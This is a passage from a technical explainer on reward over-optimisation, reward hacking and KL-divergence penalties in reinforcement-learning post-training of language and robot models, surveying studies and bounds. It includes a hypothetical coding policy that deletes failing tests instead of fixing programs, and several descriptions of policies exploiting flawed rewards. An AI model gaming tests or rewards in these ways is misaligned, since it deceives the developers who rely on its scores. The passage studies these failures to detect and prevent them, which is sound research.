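In practice, true performance still often rises and then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found this pattern again with standard best-of-n on language models. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in simulated robots. A VLA proposed up to 75 short action sequences at a time, and a simulator predicted the result of each and picked the best. The researchers added errors to this simulator, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the positions of objects, while the robot acted in an accurate one.

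On average across 60 tasks and three kinds of simulator error, more candidates still helped a little. The share of episodes that reached the goal without breaking a safety rule rose from 43.8 per cent with one candidate to 47.0 per cent with 75, compared with 49.8 per cent for an error-free simulator. On some tasks, however, performance fell as candidates were added. Safe completion of a soda handover dropped from 50 per cent with 5 candidates to 10 per cent with 75. Each of these two figures comes from only ten episodes, and Khattar and colleagues chose this task because it showed the effect strongly.

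Their analysis of individual decisions is more convincing. They took the same saved candidates and considered only actions that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe. The chosen action was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when they chose among the first 5 candidates and in 161 when they chose among all 75, so the wider search found more of the simulator's mistakes.

### Does training without a reward model avoid the problem?

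Some methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. In the tilted optimum, the ideal policy is the reference reweighted by exp(r/β), where β is now the penalty coefficient. Solving this for r gives β·log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO uses this expression as an implicit reward. Training raises it for the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

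Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty coefficients for each. Their gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

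With all three methods, the win rate rose with KL up to a point and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse as KL kept rising. The smallest model drifted furthest and over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Within each model size, training loss and implicit reward accuracy were at most weakly related to the win rate, so a developer could not have used either to decide when to stop training.

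The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The data support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL grows, but they are not enough to determine which formula is right.

The cause is somewhat different here, because no reward model scores new responses. The comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and the loss constrains only the responses they cover. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which one annotator prefers the first to the second and another prefers the reverse. If the reference policy gives all three equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained policy gives the first two equal probability. That includes a policy that splits its probability evenly between those two,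 but also one that gives nearly all of it to the third response, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial task, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

### How much divergence can the data support?

The laws above describe a given proxy, but they don't show how the distance a policy can safely move depends on the number of comparisons used to train its proxy.

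Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a limit that holds for any training method. If rewards under the reference policy have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ, a policy at divergence KL can gain at most σ·√(2·KL), which is about 4.5 at 10 nats with σ = 1. The limit applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy. The reinforcement learning law must fail wherever it predicts a larger gain than this. With α = 1, β = 0.4 and σ = 1, that happens below about 0.13 nats.

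Aouad and colleagues added the amount of data in September 2026. They find that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows like

√min(log M, K)

In this model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the policy depends on the rewards only through the comparisons. The upper limit has two parts.

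The first uses a standard inequality between averages under two distributions. For any positive number t, it gives

gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). This is the same limit as Mroueh's.

The second limit comes from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other responses, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Even if the exact rewards of the compared responses were available, the policy could do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). The smaller of the two limits applies.

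Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get close to this limit. If the annotators compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, they obtain its complete ranking, and the policy can pick from the top. The policy then comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when both budgets are large, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. Random errors in the labels change the law's constants but not its form.

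Aouad and colleagues took their gold scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The proxy reward models had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 responses and either took the best of N or reweighted the responses exponentially, as in the tilted policy. They recorded each proxy's largest gain in gold score across all optimisation strengths.

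With clean labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained about 95 to 96 per cent. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker, because the two functions have almost the same shape over this range. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0 per cent of the variation with clean labels, against 99.2 per cent for √log M, and fitted slightly better with noisy labels. Returns diminish quickly under either function. For example, √log M rises by only 40 per cent when the number of comparisons grows 500-fold.

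The resulting advice is to let the KL budget grow like log(pM), so ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more nats. A smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The rule is better for adjusting a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch, because p is a stylised measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts and nobody knows its value for a real dataset. The experiments measured only how the peak depends on M, and included no reinforcement learning. A policy trained with PPO uses KL less efficiently than best-of-n, so its best budget could be much larger than log(pM).

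The theory models a ceiling but no decline. The limit on the gain stays flat once K exceeds log(pM). In the constructions that approach this limit, the proxy scores each response by the average gold reward that the comparisons imply. These scores are sometimes wrong, but they don't overestimate the responses that a policy selects with them, so a larger budget cannot lower the expected gold reward. Performance can decline only if the proxy overestimates some of the responses the policy can reach, and the theory leaves out that kind of error.

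## Does a large divergence mean that something has gone wrong?

The KL at which true performance peaks varies widely from one proxy reward to another, so a large value does not prove that a policy is over-optimised. However, a policy far from the reference may have lost abilities that the reward did not measure, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The evidence that KL predicts forgetting is better than the evidence that it detects over-optimisation, but neither link is strong enough to judge a run by its KL alone.

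### Does drift predict forgetting?

The main evidence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, producing dozens of versions with different settings. The reinforcement learning runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For maths and chemistry, the supervised runs used correct answers from stronger models as training data. The researchers then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks, including common sense, factual knowledge and programming. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while the benchmark scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing older abilities, most severely when the new task was maths.

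A robot experiment gave the same result. OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter VLA, learned to pick up a can in simulation, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at opening and closing drawers. The supervised version imitated another robot policy's successful attempts, while the reinforcement learning version made its own attempts and received a reward for each success. When both versions were equally good at picking up the can, the reinforcement learning version had kept more of its skill with drawers.

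Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to find out what determines forgetting, which took far more runs than was practical with a language model, so they used a small network. They pretrained it to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. Using about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints saved during training, they fitted the loss of clothing accuracy as a quadratic function of each possible predictor. Forward KL from the starting network explained 96 per cent of the variation and reverse KL 93 per cent. Changes in the weights explained between 34 and 58 per cent, depending on the measure. For the language models, the KL fit explained 71 per cent.

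They measured this KL on prompts from the new task, even though the forgetting happened on other tasks. This is convenient because a developer always has the new task's prompts. They don't know why it works, and they note that they tested only toy networks and moderately sized models.

Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment on the digit task provides more than correlational evidence. They calculated which perfectly accurate labels were closest to the starting network's own outputs, and supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a policy trained with reinforcement learning matched that policy's balance of learning and forgetting. The policy's final behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that trained it.

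*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The link between KL and forgetting is less certain. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested it on two datasets and found a moderately positive correlation on one and an often negative correlation on the other, though each correlation was calculated from only six models.

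### Why does reinforcement learning stay close to the reference?

In reinforcement learning, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns from its own outputs, and from incorrect answers as well as correct ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. Training only on the policy's own correct answers caused little drift and little forgetting, as GRPO did, while training on both correct and incorrect answers from outside sources gave results like those of supervised fine-tuning. The low drift therefore seems to come from learning from the policy's own outputs. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion and found that removing the KL penalty usually made little difference to forgetting.

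A theoretical argument also supports this. Among policies that are always correct, the one closest to the reference keeps the reference's correct answers in their original proportions, since changing those proportions adds KL without adding reward. Sampling from the reference and discarding the wrong answers gives this distribution. Shenfeld and colleagues describe policy-gradient training as repeatedly filtering the policy's outputs in this way and fitting the policy to what remains. They prove that this process converges to the closest always-correct policy, under conditions they acknowledge neural networks generally don't meet.

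The proof also assumes that the policy fits the filtered outputs almost perfectly each time, whereas ordinary training takes a small gradient step. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and treat all wrong answers as one. The closest perfect policy keeps the two-to-one ratio. But if the policy has one adjustable score per answer and follows the exact gradient, the likelier answer gains faster. By the time 95 per cent of answers are correct, the ratio is about seven to one. This adds only about 0.1 nats to the minimum, so the policy stays close to the reference without reaching the closest solution. (The theorem also concerns reverse KL, while forward KL was the slightly better predictor of forgetting.)

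### Can reinforcement learning still forget badly?

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, on five tasks in turn: medical images, finding a path through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets so that the models were less likely to have seen similar questions in pretraining.

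One of their methods was GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes a single probability ratio for the whole response. With it, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 86 per cent on path-finding immediately after learning the task, and 43 per cent after the three later tasks. The table gives this model's averages over all five tasks.

| Method | Accuracy just after learning each task (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) | Loss (points) |
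|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

Luo and colleagues propose CPO, which adds a penalty to GSPO for changing the weights that moved most during earlier tasks.

Most of the path-finding ability that the model lost under GSPO was recently gained, since the original model scored only 21 per cent. But older abilities declined too. The average score on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 50.9 under GSPO and to 53.1 under GRPO.

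These results show that reinforcement learning can cause forgetting, but they are consistent with the comparison in *RL's Razor*, because supervised fine-tuning did worse still, averaging 44.9 on the outside benchmarks. It also did worse than GRPO and GSPO at the other two model sizes. Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on one new task, whereas here training on each task could overwrite what the model had learned from earlier ones.

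There is a real disagreement about where to measure KL. Luo and colleagues argue that KL on the current task can stand in for forgetting only if the old and new tasks are similar, and that what matters is KL on the old tasks. They prove that, for an old task with rewards between 0 and 1,

change in expected reward ≤ √(KL/2)

Here KL is the divergence from the old policy to the current one, measured over whole responses and averaged over the old task's prompts. The expected reward can change by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(KL/2). If the KL is 0.02 nats, accuracy can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so it doesn't rule out any change. A small KL on the old prompts therefore guarantees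 that little accuracy has been lost, but a large KL does not show that any has been lost.

Luo and colleagues found much less KL on earlier tasks with CPO than with GSPO, which is consistent with their argument. However, they did not compare forgetting with KL on the current task, so they have not tested the relationship that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Most plausibly, current-task KL predicts forgetting when drift on one task tends to spread to others at a steady rate, and that rate depends on the tasks and the training method. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives some theoretical reason to expect this, by showing that reverse-KL training barely disturbs old behaviour when old and new behaviour hardly overlap. But the training target in that analysis explicitly includes the old behaviour, which a reward for the new task alone does not.

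The usual KL penalty seems to have reduced forgetting in Luo and colleagues' experiments, although they say it does not. With the penalty, average forgetting fell from 10.9 points to 6.5 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 11.6 to 6.5 in the 2-billion one. But the smaller model also learned about 7 points less per task, so it finished slightly worse overall.

### Why is KL a poor gauge of over-optimisation?

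KL counts every change in the output probabilities, whether or not it affects the reward. Gao and colleagues add that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while increasing KL only slightly.

For example, suppose the reference begins 1 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", and training makes the policy begin every answer that way. This gives a KL of log 100, or 4.6 nats, but is merely annoying. Suppose instead that a coding policy learns to delete a failing test rather than fix the program. If the reference did this in 0.1 per cent of tasks and the policy does it in 5 per cent, with nothing else changed, the KL from this harmful change is only about 0.15 nats, roughly a thirtieth of the KL from the harmless one.

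Averaging over prompts can hide even more. If a policy changes by 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand and not at all on the others, the average is 0.01 nats. A rare but serious failure could easily go unnoticed among the ordinary fluctuations in a training log.

KL is also hard to compare between methods, since reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL than best-of-n sampling does. An ordinary value doesn't rule out a problem either, because robot policies can exploit a learned reward without drifting unusually far. KL is more useful when the method and the reward model stay fixed, as they did along each of Gao and colleagues' smooth curves.

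### Is there a dangerous level of KL?

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closest to giving a number. They used GRPO to train Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model, to refuse harmful requests while remaining helpful. They then fine-tuned these models on grade-school maths, varying the learning rate and other settings. Helpfulness dropped consistently across the models at a KL of around 0.3 nats per token. In a second experiment, with 48 settings for Mistral, most runs stayed between 0.02 and 0.3, and helpfulness collapsed above 0.3.

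A drift of 0.3 nats per token is large. Changing a 50-50 choice between two tokens to an 87-13 choice at every position would produce roughly this much drift. Over a 200-token response, it adds up to 60 nats.

I would be cautious about using 0.3 as a limit for reinforcement learning. In their experiments, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured KL from the safety-trained model during later supervised fine-tuning. The figure describes how much further change those models could take, and is weak evidence of how far a policy can safely move while it optimises a reward. It is also not a safe level for everything, because the safety reward was already falling at KL values well below 0.3. Larger models lost less at a given KL.

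The effect of a given KL divergence also depends on the starting policy, which a universal threshold would ignore. Sabbaghi and colleagues developed a version of GRPO that gives extra weight to low-scoring responses, to make the reward less sensitive to changes in the policy. After the same kinds of fine-tuning, these models kept more of their safety training than ordinary GRPO models did at similar KL.

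### What can a practitioner read off a KL curve?

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) draws on experience with small-budget language-model training to describe a failure called reference drift. The training reward rises steadily and KL from the reference keeps climbing, but scores on a held-out evaluation fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma attributes this to the policy exploiting the reward, with too weak a penalty to stop it.

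The first two signs also appear in successful runs, since learning requires some drift and an unpenalised policy usually keeps moving. The problem shows up only in the held-out scores, which have to come from something other than the training reward. Verma describes a related failure in which the policy earns reward by producing repetitive nonsense. KL rises and the reward holds steady or improves, while a separate judge model gives the answers lower scores.

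Once an independent evaluation has found a fall in held-out scores, KL can help to explain it. Verma gives the example of an evaluation that formats its prompts differently from training, which also produces a rising reward and falling evaluation scores. If KL on correctly formatted evaluation prompts is very small, the √(KL/2) limit rules out a large loss of ability on those prompts, so the evaluation itself is probably the cause. If KL is large, the policy may have become worse, but KL alone cannot show whether it has.

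A sudden jump in KL deserves more attention than a smooth climb. Verma associates spikes with reward exploitation, instability and a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, so a spike is a reason to inspect some rollouts, but it doesn't identify the cause. Verma considers falling entropy a better early warning. Verma suggests starting with a KL limit of about 0.5 and adjusting it for each setup, but doesn't specify whether the limit is per token or per response, which makes it hard to apply.

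A KL limit based on the developer's own earlier runs is more useful. If human raters or another trusted evaluation score the saved checkpoints from one run, the KL of the best checkpoint is a reasonable point at which to start checking the next run closely. A new reward model or training algorithm requires a new estimate. When two checkpoints have similar held-out scores, the one with lower KL is usually better, because it has probably forgotten less.

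To detect forgetting, it makes sense to also measure KL on a fixed set of prompts from outside the training task. These prompts need no graded answers, so they can cover many more abilities than a benchmark. A rise in KL shows which abilities have changed, and testing those abilities can then show whether they have become worse.

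## Does a penalty on divergence prevent over-optimisation?

A KL penalty can stop a policy before it over-optimises, but it penalises each nat of divergence equally, whether it comes from a real improvement or from exploiting the reward. How well the penalty works depends on its coefficient β, the kind of errors in the reward, and whether the code computes the penalty's gradient correctly. Some popular implementations do not.

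### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty in 2022. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of β. When they plotted the gold reward against KL, all the runs followed the same curve. A larger β only made a run level off earlier on the curve, much as stopping the training early would have. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, so it widened the gap between them.

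They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). They also cannot explain why PPO's built-in restraint on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

If the penalty acts like early stopping, its effect on the gold reward depends on where it stops the run. In these experiments the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to d = √KL. Suppose it gains one point per unit of d. The penalised objective is then d − β·d², which is highest at d = 1/(2β), so a fully trained policy settles at a KL of 1/(4β²). In the earlier example the gold reward peaked at 20 nats, and a β of about 0.11 would stop the run there. Halving β would let the KL reach 80 nats and leave 61 per cent of the peak gain in gold reward, while doubling it would hold the KL to 5 nats and leave 85 per cent.

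Setting β too high therefore does less harm than setting it too low, at least under this law. But developers can't work out the right β in advance if they can't observe the gold reward, and many runs end long before they reach the penalised optimum.

### What if the reward is occasionally very wrong?

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a small KL divergence does not prevent over-optimisation for some reward errors. They write the proxy reward as the true reward V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy whose average proxy reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below ε.

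For example, suppose the reward model overrates one bizarre response by a million points, and the reference produces that response with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that produces it once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves like the reference, gains 1,000 points of average proxy reward. Its KL is

0.001·log(10⁻³/10⁻¹²) + 0.999·log(0.999) ≈ 0.02 nats

At β = 0.04, the penalty for this exploit is 0.0008 points. β would have to be about 50,000 for the penalty to outweigh the reward from the exploit, and a value that high would also prevent the policy from learning anything useful.

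The general proof works the same way, by raising the total probability of responses that score above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of those responses scores more than t, so together they raise the average score by about c or more. The KL is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the reference's probability of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL approaches zero as t rises, while the average score still increases by about c or more.

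Meanwhile, if the true reward has light tails, its average barely changes, because the policy has almost no KL divergence from the reference. By the limit from Mroueh given earlier, 0.02 nats can change the average of a normally distributed true reward by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of a huge proxy reward and no real improvement catastrophic Goodhart. They prove a similar result for a method that keeps only responses above a proxy threshold, so the weakness isn't specific to KL.

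The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find one. A billion rollouts from the reference would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of including the bizarre response above, and training cannot reinforce a response that the policy never samples. The policy could still learn it gradually if similar, less extreme responses also earned inflated scores. Kwa and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the training dynamics, and that these low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies.

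A bounded reward rules out this failure. A verifier that returns 0 or 1 can't overrate a response by more than one point. Capping a learned reward has the same effect but can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

### Are light tails enough?

With light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward, the penalty does what people hope. Kwa and colleagues show that as β falls towards zero, the true reward of the optimal policy rises without limit, provided that the true reward has no upper bound. The tilted policy explains why. It multiplies each response's reference probability by

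exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β)·exp(X/β)

If X is independent of V, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V. More optimisation therefore still shifts the policy towards better responses, exactly as it would with an error-free reward, but the same shift requires more KL. If V and X are both standard normal, the true gain at 10 nats is 3.2, compared with 4.5 for an error-free reward.

Independence is the doubtful assumption, because reward models tend to overrate particular kinds of response, such as very long ones. Suppose the reference gives ordinary answers 90 per cent of the time, good answers 9.9 per cent and exploits 0.1 per cent. The proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The optimal penalised policies are:

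| β | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 0.3 | 1.75 | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 4.18 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 6.86 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Every reward here is between −1 and 2, so the reward distribution has light tails. The true reward still peaks at a β of about 0.35 and falls as β decreases further. Below that peak, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is itself over-optimised.

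### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling only. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed for the smaller model, and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's rewards on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

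Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with a method designed to find adversarial prompts. The search found nothing like the million-point response. The best input scored only about two points above ordinary text and was extremely improbable under Llama, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL of 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

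This is reassuring about those two models, which were small or medium-sized even in 2024, but it is weaker evidence about reward models in general. A sample of 30,000 responses reveals almost nothing about responses rarer than one in 30,000. That rarity corresponds to about 10 nats of selection, and reinforcement learning often selects more strongly than that. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Finally, a light-tailed proxy reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

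If real reward models have light tails, something else must explain the falling gold reward that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is dependence between the error and the true reward, as in the table above. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not.

### Does the code penalise what it should?

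Training code can only estimate the KL, and there are three common ways to do it. With r = π_ref/π for a sampled token, they are:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½·(log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The k1 and k3 estimators of KL are correct on average, while k2 is slightly biased but accurate when the policy is close to the reference. Suppose the policy chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, while the reference gives A 0.4 and B 0.6. The true KL is 0.020 nats. k1 gives 0.223 when the policy samples A and −0.182 when it samples B, while k3 gives 0.023 and 0.018. Both average to 0.020, but k3 varies far less, which is why many developers prefer it.

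A good estimate of the KL can still have a bad gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out. A change in the parameters affects the KL in two ways, because it alters the log-ratio of each response and also alters how often the policy produces that response. For any unbiased estimator k, the full gradient is

∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k·∇log π]

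The gradient of the expected KL estimate k has two terms, one from differentiating k itself and one from the policy's effect on which samples are drawn. Putting k in the loss and differentiating it gives only the first term. Subtracting k from the reward, as early RLHF did, gives only the second. Depending on the estimator, the missing term can be zero or most of the gradient.

The table shows how much this matters in the two-token example. It gives the average gradient with respect to the log-odds of A when the policy gives A a probability of 0.5 and when it gives A a probability of 0.9. The reference gives A a probability of 0.4 in both cases, so a positive gradient pulls the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models each way.

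| Estimator and place | Gradient at 0.5 | Gradient at 0.9 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | 0.101 | 0.234 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.500 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.266 | Partial or complete collapse |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages to zero and adds only noise. With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of forward KL, which nearly matches the correct gradient when the policies are close but differs substantially when they are not. Tang and Munos regard this as an accident. All of the restraint comes from the r − 1 term, which is included only to reduce the variance of the estimate. Without it, the estimate would still be correct on average, but the penalty would not restrain the policy.

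k3 in the reward is the worst of the four. At a probability of 0.9 its gradient has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference. When the policy samples B, which it has almost abandoned, k3 is 3.2, but it is only 0.26 for A. The algorithm therefore learns to avoid B, the very token that would bring it back. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to high bias and variance in the gradient, and this example shows one way the bias can do harm.

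GRPO normally uses k3 in the loss, so its optimal policy differs from the exponential tilt. For a single choice with a forward KL penalty, Tang and Munos give the optimal policy as β·π_ref/(λ − r), where r is now the reward and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, this policy gives the worst answer a probability of 0.03 when β is 0.1, whereas the exponential tilt gives it about one in 100 million. This is another reason the same β can have different effects in different setups.

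An early token can lead the policy into text that the reference model would be very unlikely to generate, so the penalty on that token should include the divergence it causes later. Losses that treat each token separately omit this later divergence. Putting the k1 estimator in the reward includes it, provided the code sums the penalty over the response.

How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with β = 0.001, and the correct gradient and k3 in the loss gave similar reward at each level of KL. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL between them, which started out large. The correct token-level gradient reduced the KL steadily, k3 in the loss reduced it only slightly, and gradients for the whole response worked best.

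Shah and colleagues also found that k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss in ordinary maths training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 problems with KL coefficients (β) from 0.05 to 1. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored 64.0 per cent on a standard maths test with k1 in the reward and 61.3 per cent with k3 in the loss. On college science questions outside the training task, the average relative advantage of k1 in the reward was 19 per cent for Qwen but only about 4 per cent for Llama. Putting the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which also gives the correct gradient, beat k3 in the loss too.

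### Why do experiments with the penalty disagree?

Some published comparisons found the penalty essential and others found it useless or harmful.

| Experiment | Values of β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images, 7-billion-parameter model (Chen, Yu and colleagues) | 0, 0.005 | Reward collapsed without the penalty; average accuracy was 52.9% without it and 55.1% with it |
| Writing GPU programs, 32-billion-parameter model (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues) | 0, 0.001, 0.01 | The penalty slowed learning and did not improve stability |
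| Maths with fresh rollouts, 7- and 8-billion-parameter models (Shah and colleagues) | 0.05 to 1 | Accuracy fell as β rose, even with the correct gradient |
| Maths and number puzzles with stale rollouts, 7- and 4-billion-parameter models (Shah and colleagues) | 0, 0.005 | Training was unstable without the penalty and stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss |

In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on questions about images, with and without a divergence penalty. Without the penalty, the training reward collapsed after step 300, entropy was lower and response length fluctuated dramatically. The model trained with the penalty was more accurate on all five benchmarks.

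Part of the penalty's benefit may have come from easy questions. Questions the model always answers correctly have zero advantage, but they still contribute to the penalty, which holds the policy near its old, successful behaviour. When Chen and colleagues removed the easiest questions and kept the penalty, average accuracy dropped from 55.1 to 52.8 per cent, almost the same as without the penalty.

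*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite outcome. Its model, trained from QwQ-32B, writes CUDA kernels (small programs that run on graphics chips) and revises them over several turns. After longer training, the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The original model always began its reasoning with "Okay," but about 15 steps before the nonsense appeared, the trained one started to open with phrases such as "Okay Amigos", which was an early sign of the problem.

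A KL penalty did not prevent the breakdown. With β = 0.001, the reward plateaued while the unpenalised run kept improving. Limiting gradient size and changing how the loss adjusts for response length delayed the nonsensical output until step 100.

These two experiments probably disagree because the breakdowns had different causes. Stale rollouts can't explain the disagreement, since both experiments took two gradient steps per batch. Kevin broke down within 100 steps. The model had already been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, and its reward grew with the speed of the program. The image model, which collapsed much later, was an ordinary instruction-tuned model whose reward was almost entirely right-or-wrong. Neither group reports repeating its comparison with different random seeds, so chance may explain some of the difference.

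The two experiments by Shah and colleagues are easier to reconcile. Training on fresh rollouts was already stable, so the penalty mostly limited the policy's improvement. When rollouts were up to 10 updates old, training broke down without a penalty, and a β of only 0.005 stabilised it.

These experiments mostly concern collapse. They used automatic checks instead of learned reward models, and none tracked a separate gold reward as the policy drifted. They show that a penalty sometimes prevents collapse, but they can't show that it stops a policy from exploiting a flawed reward.

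When the problem is what the reward measures, changing the reward may help more than changing β. *Where to Look* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to move through simulated rooms until its view matched a target picture. Supervised training on an expert's routes gave a success rate of 50.8 per cent. GRPO on isolated steps, scored against the expert's action, made the model worse. GRPO on complete attempts in the simulator raised the success rate slightly, to 51.4 per cent.

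### Why did many reasoning recipes drop the penalty?

Researchers originally added the penalty because they distrusted the reward model. They have less reason to distrust a verifier, and because its reward is bounded, catastrophic Goodhart cannot occur. Long training on reasoning is also meant to change the policy a great deal. Baronio and colleagues set β to zero so that their model could deviate freely from its starting point. Dropping the penalty also saves the compute needed to run the reference model on every rollout.

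DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, has no KL penalty, and *ARMOR* reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of just 0.001. However, *iGRPO* (Hatamizadeh, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2026) keeps a k3 penalty in the loss while training a model to draft several answers and then improve on the best one.

Even with a correct verifier, there is reason to limit divergence, because a policy can learn habits that work on the training problems and fail on new ones. Training reward then rises while accuracy on unseen problems falls. *ARMOR* also calls this over-optimisation. It fits the usual definition if accuracy on new problems is the gold reward, but the cause is poor generalisation, which can occur without any error in the verifier.

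### What happens if the penalty is made stronger?

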